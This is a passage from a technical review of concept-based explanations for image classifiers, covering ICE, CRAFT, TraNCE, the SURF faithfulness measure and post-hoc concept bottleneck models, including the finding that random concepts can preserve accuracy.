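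NMF was close to PCA in fidelity and far ahead in recognition, so if fidelity and recognition trade off, they don't do so at a constant rate. K-means had worse fidelity than NMF and no better recognition, so a method can have lower fidelity without better recognition.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, people who saw PCA components were as confident as those who saw NMF concepts but answered correctly about half as often. Satisfaction ratings also barely differed between the methods. A study that measured only how clear people found an explanation could easily have missed the difference in accuracy.

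With about 17 people per group, the study's estimates are rough. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which probably removed more people from the PCA groups and, if so, made PCA look better than it was. On the other hand, they illustrated each component with images that scored high on it. This may have made PCA look worse, because a PCA component can also have strongly negative scores, which these images don't show.

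A larger problem is that the fidelity and recognition results come from different numbers of concepts. The factorisations in the human study had ten concepts each, and participants saw the five with the highest weights. The 2–5% loss of accuracy applies to 30 or more concepts. The loss is larger with ten, and the study doesn't show that people could make sense of 30. Together, the results therefore don't show that ICE gives recognisable concepts with a 2–5% loss.

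### Crops and sub-concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF but applies it to random crops of the training images, averaging each crop's feature maps before factoring them. Fel and colleagues argue that ICE would treat grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This seems mistaken, because ICE puts the patches from all positions into the same matrix and uses the same directions for all of them.

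CRAFT's more distinctive step is recursive factorization. A concept from a late layer may mix several things, so the method takes the 10% of crops that score highest for it and factors their activations in an earlier layer. To test the sub-concepts, Fel, Picard and colleagues showed people five crops from one class, four from the same concept and one intruder. Machine-learning experts found the intruder 70.2% of the time for the original concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). Non-experts found it 61.1% and 67.0% of the time (*p* = 0.043). When asked whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or the sub-concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about three times out of four.

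Concepts that people can recognise don't always help them predict a network's answers. In a separate experiment, people used explanations to learn to predict those answers on new images. A score of 1 means that they did as well as people with no explanation. On huskies and wolves, where the network had a bias to discover, CRAFT scored 1.53 and an older clustering method called ACE scored 1.15. On images of leaves, the scores were 1.15 and 1.05. On two species of fox, they were 0.87 and 0.78, so people did slightly worse with either method than with no explanation.

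CRAFT also estimates each concept's importance with a total Sobol index. It multiplies each concept's score by a separate random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the features and records how much the class score varies. A concept's index is the share of that variation that would remain, on average, if all the other random numbers were fixed. To check the indices, the researchers removed concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly the class score fell. It fell faster than when they ranked the concepts with TCAV, an earlier method that uses gradients. This tests the ranking of the concepts and doesn't measure how much accuracy the factorisation loses.

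### Replacing the linear factorisation

Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *TraNCE* that a product of two matrices is too simple to describe a network's features, and they replace it with a variational autoencoder. One small network, the encoder, compresses the activations into concept scores, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from those scores. Training adds randomness to the scores so that similar scores produce similar activations. As in ICE, the rest of the classifier then runs on the rebuilt activations.

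Akpudo and colleagues report two measures, fidelity and coherence, and call their average the Faith score. Fidelity is based on ICE's relative error in the class scores, apparently subtracted from 100% so that higher is better. Coherence measures how closely the original and rebuilt predictions rise and fall together, from 0 to 100%. The table gives averages over the four classes they compared in detail (two dogs and two birds), with 32 concepts each.

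| Method | Fidelity, ResNet50 (%) | Coherence, ResNet50 (%) | Fidelity, InceptionV3 (%) | Coherence, InceptionV3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE with NMF | 95.4 | 99.7 | 94.9 | 99.6 |
| ICE with PCA | 97.7 | 99.8 | 97.3 | 99.9 |
| CRAFT | 98.3 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 99.8 |
| TraNCE | 98.2 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 99.9 |

TraNCE has clearly higher fidelity than ICE with NMF, but CRAFT, which uses a linear factorisation, does about as well as TraNCE. The results therefore don't support the claim by Akpudo and colleagues that a valid decomposition should be non-linear. The differences between the best methods are also smaller than the inconsistencies in the reported results. For example, TraNCE's fidelity for the Australian kelpie dog breed, on ResNet50 with 32 concepts, is 94% in one part of the paper and 97.9% in another.

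Coherence does little to distinguish these methods, which all score above 99% on average, so averaging it with fidelity mostly makes them look more alike. It also compares predictions rather than images, so it doesn't establish that a concept looks the same from one image to the next. If an explanation halved every class score, its fidelity would fall by half but its coherence wouldn't change.

In nine classes and six networks, Akpudo and colleagues found that between 15 and 24 of the 32 concepts clearly contrasted with one another. They describe the rest as duplicated, ambiguous or complex, and note that these didn't affect the Faith score. The score can therefore be high even when a quarter to a half of the concepts are of little use to a reader. Raising the number of concepts from 8 to 32 increased the score only slightly.

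A non-linear decoder makes a concept's contribution to a class harder to determine, which none of these scores measures. In ICE, the contribution is the concept's score times a fixed weight, and a reader can add up the contributions. In TraNCE, the effect of raising one concept's score can depend on all the others, so no fixed weight gives its exact contribution.

### Adding up the concepts as a reader would

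Kumar and Ahuja (2026) start from this hidden drawback in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They write that simplifying a model's computation to make it interpretable "inevitably" makes the explanation less faithful, and argue that earlier studies seemed to avoid this trade-off only because they measured faithfulness badly.

Their first complaint is about the surrogate, the calculation that turns concepts into a prediction. ICE rebuilds the features and runs the original classifier on them. ConceptSHAP, a method that searches for concepts that preserve accuracy, trains an additional network with about a million parameters to rebuild them. A reader who sees only a few concepts and their importance scores can't do either calculation, so a good result may come more from the surrogate than from the explanation. Neither surrogate uses those importance scores, so wrong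 scores can't lower the result. Both studies also measured errors only for the correct or top class.

The second complaint is about deletion tests like CRAFT's, which remove important concepts and measure how far the prediction falls. Setting a concept to zero may not fully remove it, or may disturb other concepts. The altered features may also be unlike any a real image produces, and a network can behave unpredictably on such inputs.

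Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure they call Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. Its surrogate multiplies each concept's score by its stated importance and adds the results:

predicted score of class *i* = α*ᵢ*₁*p*ᵢ₁ + α*ᵢ*₂*p*ᵢ₂ + … + α*ᵢ*ₖ*p*ᵢₖ

Here *p*ᵢ₁ is the image's score on the first concept for class *i*, and α*ᵢ*₁ is that concept's importance. They compare the result with the network's output in two ways. The first averages the absolute error in the scores over all classes. The second converts both sets of scores into probabilities and halves the sum of the absolute differences, which gives 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely different ones. For example, if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, the surrogate gives it 0.32, and both spread the rest evenly over the other classes, the second error is 0.63, even though "cat" is the most likely class in both.

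To test the measures themselves, they built explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The perfect explanation has one concept per class, with the classifier's weight vector for that class as the concept and the vector's length as its importance. They then randomised the importance scores, which raised SURF's probability error from 0 to 0.862, and then the concepts too, which raised it to 0.883. ICE's surrogate gave an error of 0 for both the perfect explanation and the one with random importance scores, because it doesn't use those scores. ConceptSHAP's surrogate gave an error of 0.865 for the perfect explanation and only 0.125 for the fully random one, so it seems to have learned to classify from random concepts.

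Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods with five concepts per class. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 that distinguishes 101 kinds of object.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Average score error | Probability error | Same top class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2 |
| ConceptSHAP | Search for directions that preserve accuracy | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3 |
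| CRAFT | NMF on crops | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ICE | NMF on patches | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| MCD | Several directions per concept | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| HU-MCD | As MCD, from segmented images | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Long list of features, five active at a time | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder shifts about a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. The results also vary a lot between networks. In the supplement, they report that SURF's surrogate, applied to ICE's explanations, chose the same top class as the network for 93.7% of images on a VGG11 but only 50.3% on an InceptionV3.

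They suggest that the main cause is how most methods learn their concepts. ICE, for example, finds the concepts for "cat" using only images the network classifies as cats. SURF then uses those concepts to predict the "cat" score of a photograph of a chair, although the concepts were never meant to describe a chair's features. MCD and HU-MCD do better because each concept covers several directions. The sparse autoencoder learns one set of concepts from all the classes.

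Adding concepts didn't always help. ICE, CRAFT, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP improved only marginally or got worse on at least one of the two measures. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. ICE's own study found that fidelity rose with the number of concepts, but that study rebuilt the features and let the classifier weight them. A likely explanation is that extra concepts add information, but their stated importance scores don't add up to the class score.

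### How far the criticism reaches

ICE can be defended well against the charge of complexity. On the last layer, rebuilding the features and applying the classifier's weights gives the same result as multiplying each concept score by its entry in *PW*. In the example of cars and bicycles, 1.5 × 3 and the weighted sum of the rebuilt features (1.5, 1.5, 0) both equal 4.5. SURF's and ICE's surrogates are therefore the same when *PW* is used for the importance scores. The randomisation test is also unfair to ICE in this setting, since ICE's importance scores follow from the directions and the classifier and can't be wrong independently of them. The charge of complexity is stronger against ConceptSHAP and would also apply to TraNCE, since both rebuild features with a non-linear network.

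CRAFT's importance scores were never meant as weights in a sum. A Sobol index is a share of variation, so it can't be negative, even for a concept that counts against a class, and it need not be on the same scale as the class scores. CRAFT's probability error of 0.878 may mostly reflect this mismatch. Kumar and Ahuja could fairly reply that readers see these numbers next to the concepts and will naturally treat them as weights, but that would make the result a criticism of how CRAFT presents its concepts rather than evidence that the concepts have lost the information needed to classify.

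CDISCO's results strongly suggest that the two problems are separate. It finds its directions by singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA and is the best linear method for reconstructing features. Yet SURF's surrogate, applied to CDISCO's explanations, matched the network's prediction on only 0.2% of images, while random guessing would match about 1%. This is probably due to how the method weights the directions, not to what they leave out.

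The probability measure is also very sensitive to scale. If a surrogate's class scores are all too small, its probabilities become nearly equal, and the error is large even when the ranking is right. In the test with random importance scores, SURF's surrogate still chose the same top class for 97.5% of images, even though its probability error was 0.862. Multiplying each method's scores by one constant, chosen on training images, would show how much of the error comes from scale alone.

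ICE and CRAFT explain one class at a time, so requiring them to reproduce all 101 class scores seems stricter than most readers need. Someone who asks why the network labelled a photograph "cat" may not care how well the cat concepts predict the "chair" score or describe photographs of chairs. They probably do care about "lynx", though, because the label depends on which score is higher. In the example above, "wheel" explained most of the car score but not why the network scored "car" above "bicycle". Errors on similar classes are therefore a weakness of these explanations.

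Deletion tests have a partial defence too. Fel, Boutin and colleagues show that on the last layer, removing a concept changes the class score by exactly that concept's contribution, because no later non-linear layer can distort the effect of unusual features. They also prove that, on this layer, four common importance measures rank concepts in the best possible order for deletion tests. This defence doesn't cover the residual, or methods such as ACE and MCD, whose original tests removed concepts from the image itself. Deleting "wheel" would also cause a large drop of 4.5 in both the car and bicycle scores, even though the concept can't tell the two classes apart.

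Kumar and Ahuja claim that simplification must reduce faithfulness, but they assume this rather than test it. They don't measure interpretability, so they can't show that less faithful explanations are more interpretable. Their perfect explanation is a simple sum with one direction per class, and it loses nothing, though few people could say what the direction stands for. They accept that SURF needs to be paired with a test of interpretability and that it applies only to a network's final layer. Some loss is hard to avoid when an explanation has to be both short and made of recognisable concepts. ICE's comparison with PCA suggests that, at a given length, requiring recognisable concepts adds fairly little to that loss.

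## Replacing the final classifier with one that reads concepts

Kumar and Ahuja objected that a reader who sees only concepts and importance scores often cannot redo the calculation behind a prediction. One way round this is to make the predictions themselves with a simple calculation on concepts. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) keep a trained network's features but replace its final classifier with a new one that takes only concept scores as input. Readers can then add up each concept's contribution to a prediction, and any loss of accuracy affects the predictions that users get. But accuracy is a weak test of the concepts, because a linear classifier can do almost as well with random ones if it has enough of them.

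### From concept directions to class scores

For each concept, such as "stripes", Yuksekgonul and colleagues collect 50 images that show it and 50 that don't. They run these through the frozen network and fit a linear boundary between the two sets of features. The direction perpendicular to that boundary becomes the concept direction *v*. An image with features *x* then has the concept score

score = (*x* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

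With features (3, 1) and direction (1, 1), the score is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The example images can come from another dataset, so nobody has to label the network's own training images with concepts.

For each class, the new classifier computes a weighted sum of the concept scores. Training penalizes the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a hybrid version with a residual, a second linear classifier that reads the original features directly. The table compares both versions with an unrestricted classifier on the original features. All figures are percentages.

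| Task | Network | Measure | Original | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet50 | Accuracy | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet50 | Accuracy | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| 20 everyday objects (COCO-Stuff) | CLIP ResNet50 | Mean average precision | 77.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| 200 bird species (CUB) | ResNet18 | Accuracy | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | Inception | AUROC | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
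| Skin lesions (ISIC) | Inception | AUROC | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. Mean average precision measures how well the model ranks images that contain an object above images that don't. The CLIP ResNet50 is a convolutional network trained as part of a vision-language model to match pictures with captions. The bird and skin networks are ordinary image classifiers.

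Yuksekgonul and colleagues claim that any network can become a concept bottleneck without losing performance. This is roughly true of the hybrid model, but not of a model that uses the concepts alone. They call the concepts-only results comparable to the original network's on every dataset except CIFAR-100, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 11 points. They also say that eight concepts are enough to match the original network on both skin datasets, but AUROC on ISIC fell by 8.5 points.

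The small loss on HAM10000 is less surprising given that separating benign from malignant lesions takes only one number per image, and that the eight concepts include patterns dermatologists already use for this purpose. CIFAR-100, by contrast, has 100 classes, and its 170 general concepts, such as "snow" and "blurriness", were not chosen to distinguish them.

The loss on birds may come partly from how the concept directions were found. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a bottleneck on the same frozen ResNet18 with the same 112 concepts, but with concept labels for every training image. It reached 62.9%, slightly more than the original classifier, so using those concepts doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. However, it needed about 20 times as many labels to match the post-hoc version. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) had already found that concepts are harder to recover from a finished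 network. Linear predictions of the concepts from such a network had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for a network trained to have a bottleneck.

### What the residual does to the explanation

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit the residual last, with the concept weights already fixed. The hybrid's class scores are

scores = *VCx* + *Rx*

where the rows of *C* are the concept directions, *V* holds the weights on the concepts, and *R* holds the weights of the residual. If *W* is the original classifier, the choice *R* = *W* − *VC* gives scores of exactly *Wx*. This works for any *V* and *C*, including useless ones, so the hybrid could recover the original accuracy even if the concepts meant nothing.

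Switching off the residual gives a rough measure of how much accuracy bypasses the concepts. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls from 68.0% to 52.0%, so nearly a quarter of the hybrid's correct answers depend on the residual. On birds, accuracy falls by only 2.2 points. These figures could understate the residual's role, because it may also supply most of the score on images that the concepts alone would get right. Switching off the concepts instead would help to show this, since a very small drop in accuracy would mean that the listed concepts hardly matter to the hybrid's answers.

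Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly changes predictions in which the concept classifier has low confidence, and they report that on CIFAR these changes correct mistakes. The corrections improve accuracy but make the concepts a worse explanation of the predictions for those images. Suppose the concepts give "maple" a score of 4.0 and "oak" 3.5, and the residual changes the scores to 3.0 and 4.5. The hybrid predicts "oak", although the concepts still give "maple" the higher score.

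The residual can also preserve information that a user tries to remove. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on misleading images, such as tables that always appeared with dogs, then tested them on tables without dogs. They corrected the bottleneck by setting the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero and enlarging the remaining weights. Across ten such cases, this raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0% with concepts alone, but only from 65.7% to 71.3% with the residual. The difference fits their explanation that the residual still carried information about the removed concept.

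The gap between results with and without the residual largely disappeared in a second experiment, where 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove. Accuracy rose by 9.9 points without the residual and 9.4 with it. That experiment used features and concepts from CLIP, so a residual may interfere with corrections more in some networks than in others.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, reject such side channels altogether, because part of the prediction then doesn't depend on concepts people can understand. Without a side channel, every class score has to come from the concept scores, but accuracy is still not a fair test of the concepts.

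### Why random concepts can lose nothing

Suppose a network produces 512 features *x* and its final classifier computes class scores *Wx*, leaving out the constants. A bottleneck with 512 concepts computes the scores *c* = *Cx*, where *C* is a 512 × 512 matrix. If *C* is invertible, then

*Wx* = *WC*⁻¹*Cx* = (*WC*⁻¹)*c*

A linear classifier with weights *WC*⁻¹ therefore gives every image the same class scores as the original, even if the rows of *C* have no meaning. A matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution is invertible with probability 1, so 512 random "concepts" can preserve the network's accuracy exactly. The rotation argument is the special case in which *C*⁻¹ is the transpose of *C*.

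Take a network with two features, *x*₁ for wheels and *x*₂ for feathers, that scores "bicycle" as *x*₁ − *x*₂. We replace the features with two arbitrary mixtures and attach unrelated words to them:

"links" = *x*₁ + *x*₂

"handle" = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂

The same bicycle score is now 3 × "links" − 2 × "handle". An image with features (2, 0) scores 2 for both words, so its bicycle score is 6 − 4 = 2. An image with features (0, 2) scores 2 for "links" and 4 for "handle", so its bicycle score is 6 − 8 = −2. Both results are the same as before, so the classifier still works perfectly, but its explanation makes no sense.

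Fewer concepts can be enough if the features vary in fewer independent ways than there are filters. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove this for features that lie in a flat *m*-dimensional space, where *x* = *Uz* for a list *z* of *m* numbers. If *P* contains at least *m* random directions, the concept scores are *c* = *PUz*, and the classifier can recover the features as

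*x* = *U*(*PU*)†*c*

The symbol † marks the pseudoinverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that aren't square. For example, if a third filter always equals the sum of the first two, every image has features (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*). The random directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2) give the scores 2*a* + *b* and 2*a* + 3*b*. These two scores determine *a* and *b*, and so all three features.

Real features probably don't lie in a flat space. For curved spaces, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on an older theorem, under which the number of random directions needed grows in proportion to *m* but only logarithmically with the number of filters. The classifier may then have to be non-linear to recover the features.

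Their experiments suggest that linear classifiers already come close in practice. They froze random concept directions and trained only a linear classifier on the scores, with a penalty that favours using few concepts. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of the same network without a bottleneck. They saw this on birds with a ResNet18, on artificial shapes with a small convolutional network, and on CIFAR with CLIP's ResNet50. Bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size.

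Random words have the same effect when CLIP turns them into directions. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that a large enough bank of random words can match an interpretable one. It suggests that a reasonable number of concepts lies between log₂*n* and *d*, where *n* is the number of classes and *d* the number of dimensions in the concept directions. For 200 bird species the lower limit is 8, since eight yes-or-no concepts can form 256 patterns. With 512 dimensions the upper limit is 512, the case in the derivation above. Published banks for the same 200 species range from 32 to 10,000 concepts, and at the top of that range high accuracy is almost no evidence that the words are meaningful.

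According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), random words can already preserve accuracy when there are about half as many words as features, so this problem may begin well below *d*.

In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0% to 60.0% by replacing 170 labelled concepts with 527 text concepts from CLIP. They credit the richer concepts, but the concept bank also tripled in size, which makes the result harder to interpret. A bank of 527 random words would have shown how much of the gain came from size alone.

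### Right answers from wrong concepts

None of this proves that a bottleneck with sensible concepts ignores their meaning. Schmalwasser and colleagues checked the concepts directly using Elements, a set of artificial images in which the shape, colour and texture of every object are known. A small convolutional network supplied the features, and the bottleneck's task was to assign single objects to 36 classes, such as "red striped square".

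The researchers learned the concepts from several sources and measured how often the concept predictions were right. They then compared a classifier that learned its weights from the concept scores, as usual, with one that applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. If the second classifier fails, the scores can't be measuring the concepts they are named after.

| Source of the concepts | Concepts correct (%) | Learned classifier correct (%) | Correct rule (%) |
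|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, very different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every case, so its accuracy didn't show whether the concepts were detected correctly. With concepts from Grounding DINO, which finds objects in an image from a text description, the correct rule barely beat guessing (about 3%). The 85% in its row probably overstates how well it detects concepts, because most concepts are absent from any one image and a model that rarely detects anything can still be right most of the time.

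Random labelling errors did little harm because, unlike systematic errors, they average out during training. If a labelling model systematically labels every image containing water as "boat", the "boat" direction will point partly towards water. Schmalwasser and colleagues show mathematically that label errors pull the learned directions away from the best ones only if the errors correlate with the network's features.

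Concepts learned from one kind of image can also fail on another, even with perfect labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose testing for this by training a classifier on the images' features to tell the two kinds apart. The easier they are to tell apart, the more concept errors one should expect. Across four sets of Elements images, the test's results correlated with the actual errors at above 0.9. The test is practical because it needs no concept labels for the new images, but four artificial datasets are limited evidence.

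Their measure of systematic label errors looks less reliable. It ranks Grounding DINO's labels slightly above those of CLIP and DINOv3, although the correct rule did far worse with Grounding DINO's labels. It also requires true concept labels, which most users of these methods lack.

The classifier may not use concepts as intended even when they are correct. A "wheel" score of 0.7 and one of 0.9 may both mean that a wheel is present, but if bicycles tend towards 0.7 and cars towards 0.9, the classifier can tell them apart by the exact score, which is called information leakage. On one leakage measure, where lower is better, the bottleneck with perfect concepts scored 0.56, worse than the 0.41 of the bottleneck trained on very different images. Concept errors and leakage are separate problems, and a classifier can be highly accurate despite having both.

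### Adding a non-linear step

Tapli and colleagues attribute the success of random concepts to what they call the linearity problem. Many recent bottlenecks compute concept scores with one matrix and class scores with another. Applying one matrix after the other is the same as applying their product, so the whole model is equivalent to an ordinary linear classifier on the features. In their tests on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, such a model exceeded 85% accuracy with concepts such as "hboxpfschan" and did about as well with terms from Roman law.

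This problem comes from combining linear steps with a large number of concepts. Five concept scores can vary in at most five independent ways, so a linear model with five concepts can't reproduce every classifier that uses hundreds of features. The set of meaningless strings had 2,500 entries, more than the 2,048 features of the ResNet-50 in the experiment.

The remedy adds a second layer before the concept scores and sets negative values to zero between the two layers. Both layers learn to predict how well each concept matches an image according to SAIL, a vision-language model. A linear classifier generally can't undo this non-linear step, so it can no longer recover the original features just by changing its weights. With the new design, replacing relevant concepts with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points.

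That is a large improvement, but the irrelevant concepts still gave about 60% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing. The concept scores evidently still carry a lot of information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. Tapli and colleagues accept that their models need further tests for leakage.

The non-linear step also lowers accuracy when the concepts are relevant. To recover some of the lost accuracy, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, training the final classifier to imitate the class scores of an unrestricted linear classifier on the same features.

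| Classifier on ResNet-50 features | ImageNet100 accuracy (%) | Places365 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted linear classifier | 91.30 | 47.33 |
| Non-linear bottleneck | 82.27 | 33.64 |
| Non-linear bottleneck with distillation | 85.47 | 35.44 |

Even with distillation, the bottleneck lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy on 100 kinds of object and 12 on 365 kinds of scene. The loss depends on which vision-language model supplies the concept scores. On ImageNet100, the same ResNet features gave 85.56% accuracy with SAIL, 87.00% with FLAIR, 89.16% with CLIP and 90.12% with SigLIP. Switching from SAIL to SigLIP reduced the loss from nearly 6 points to just over 1.

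SigLIP's scores might match the named concepts better, or they might leak more information about the classes, so its result doesn't show that its concepts are the most meaningful. Repeating the irrelevant-word test with each model would help to distinguish these explanations. Tapli and colleagues also tried newer transformer-based image models. The best of them, Perception Encoder, reached 93.56% to 96.14% with a bottleneck and 96.56% without one. Its losses were smaller, but this provides little evidence about convolutional networks.

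Tapli and colleagues also propose checking a set of concepts before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, convert the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts had an entropy of 3.66 and Roman law terms 4.50, out of a maximum of 4.61. On birds, the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for attributes annotated by people and 4.49 for Roman law terms. The check seems good at rejecting absurd concepts for everyday objects, but it may help less with species that differ in fine details. It also relies entirely on the vision-language model, so it doesn't test whether a convolutional network's own features represent the concept.

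### Accuracy with five concepts per decision

Limiting how many concepts the classifier can use for each decision also makes random concepts fail. In the example with wheels and feathers, recovering just the wheel feature takes both random words, since *x*₁ = 2 × "links" − "handle". With 512 random directions, recovering one feature usually takes all 512. A classifier that can use only a few concepts can't recover the features this way, so its accuracy depends more on what each concept represents.

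De Santis and colleagues measure this with the number of contributing concepts, or NCC. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. For each image and class, they add the contributions from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. The NCC is this count averaged over all images and classes.

Suppose four concepts add 3.0, −1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to a class score. Their absolute values sum to 5.0, and 95% of that is 4.75. The two largest sum to 4.5 and the three largest to 4.9, so the count is 3. Concepts outside the count can still contribute up to 5% of the total, so an NCC of five doesn't cap every decision at five concepts.

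An earlier measure counts the concepts with non-zero weights for each class. De Santis and colleagues argue that this measure is too strict for tasks with few classes, because a limit of five per class allows only 15 concepts in total for three classes. A class may need many concepts to cover all its varieties, even if each image uses only a few.

De Santis and colleagues take the concepts for their own bottleneck from the network. They train a sparse autoencoder on the frozen features and show a multimodal language model ten images that strongly activate each autoencoder feature and ten that don't. The language model proposes a name for the feature, then labels about 1,000 images according to whether the named concept is present. They train a new concept layer on those labels because the name is only a guess at what the autoencoder feature responds to. Finally, they fit a sparse linear classifier.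 The method produced 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

They compared the result, called M-CBM, with three other designs. LF-CBM takes concept names from a language model and concept scores from CLIP, VLG-CBM labels images with Grounding DINO, and DN-CBM applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's features. Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent at an NCC of 5, followed by the average accuracy across NCCs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

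| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | Skin lesions, classes weighted equally | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 75.37 | 76.15 |
| LF-CBM | 58.08 / 71.09 | 61.44 / 67.55 | 64.29 / 67.30 | 62.20 / 69.08 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet50 | 38.21 / 48.98 | 35.38 / 54.61 | 39.85 / 52.85 | 46.71 / 57.24 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP transformer | 48.12 / 66.19 | 43.92 / 56.08 | 42.47 / 53.56 | 60.23 / 69.98 |
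| VLG-CBM, revised labelling | 69.12 / 72.25 | 64.55 / 72.61 | 64.63 / 70.80 | too costly to run |
| M-CBM | 73.70 / 74.18 | 72.75 / 75.51 | 70.14 / 71.54 | 72.18 / 73.64 |

The original networks are a ResNet18 for birds and ResNet50s for the other tasks. LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and M-CBM use features from these networks, although all three depend on models trained on images and text for their concept labels. The DN-CBM rows use CLIP's features instead, so the difference in accuracy from the original network is partly due to the different features.

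Every bottleneck was less accurate than the original model, but each improved when it could use more concepts. With an NCC of five, M-CBM lost 3.0 points on birds, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions. LF-CBM lost 18.6 points on birds under the same limit, so much of the accuracy loss that seems to come from interpretability is due to the choice of concepts.

For birds, the figure at an NCC of five is much better evidence that the concepts matter than the average is. De Santis and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with random words in place of the concept names. Real concepts gave M-CBM an advantage at an NCC of three to five, but random words did about as well from about ten upwards. Five of the six settings in the average are in that higher range.

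A low NCC doesn't rule out leakage either. The original version of VLG-CBM labels each concept only on images of the classes a language model has assigned it to. If "handle" is marked as present only in pictures of cardinals, a model that learns "handle" is learning to recognize cardinals. With random words, this version came close to the full network's accuracy on birds at an NCC of about 1.5. De Santis and colleagues therefore used a revised version that labels every concept on all images. Accuracy then fell substantially with both real and random words, but random words still did far better than chance. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the NCC doesn't eliminate leakage.

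In a test of its concept predictions, M-CBM ranked an image with a typical bird concept above one without it about 90% of the time. The figures were 81% for skin lesions and 89% for ImageNet. But the language model supplied the labels for both training and this test, so the result mainly shows that the concepts are consistent and learnable. It can't show that people would label the images the same way.

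M-CBM loses accuracy at an NCC of five both because it bases each decision on so few concepts and because those concepts must be nameable. A classifier on the network's original filters, or on the unnamed autoencoder features, would also lose accuracy if it had to base each decision on five of them. Comparing such a classifier with M-CBM would separate the two effects, as the comparison with principal components did for ICE.

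*Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes PCBM-ReD, a related design that applies the limit at an earlier step. It also takes concepts from the network's own representation, and uses a multimodal language model to describe and score them. It then selects a set of concepts, rebuilds each image's features from a sparse combination of them, and trains a linear layer on the rebuilt features. Because that layer is linear, readers can still calculate each concept's contribution to a class score, as in ICE.

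The invertible-matrix argument doesn't apply directly to PCBM-ReD, because selecting a few concepts for each image is a non-linear step. A handful of random directions will usually reconstruct several hundred features badly. The size of the error depends on the number of concepts allowed per image and the size of the concept bank, so a fair test would give random directions the same limits as the concepts.

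## Testing on people which features and explanations they can use

A linear classifier can be accurate with meaningless words as its concepts, so accuracy is little evidence that people can use an explanation. Overlap with labelled regions is only a substitute for testing people. Researchers who run such tests set different tasks. Some have people pick out another image that shows the same feature or predict the network's answer. Others ask people which explanation they prefer or whether they trust the network. Good results on one task don't guarantee good results on another. In the ICE study, for instance, people were confident about components that they often failed to match.

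### Single filters against concept directions

*Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2024) compared single filters with concept directions from the same network, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Each participant saw a right panel of nine photographs that strongly activated a feature and a left panel of nine that hardly activated it. Between the panels were two more photographs, and the participant chose the one that shared visual elements with the right panel. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. If a filter responds to both cats' heads and car bumpers, its right panel may mix the two, which makes the choice harder.

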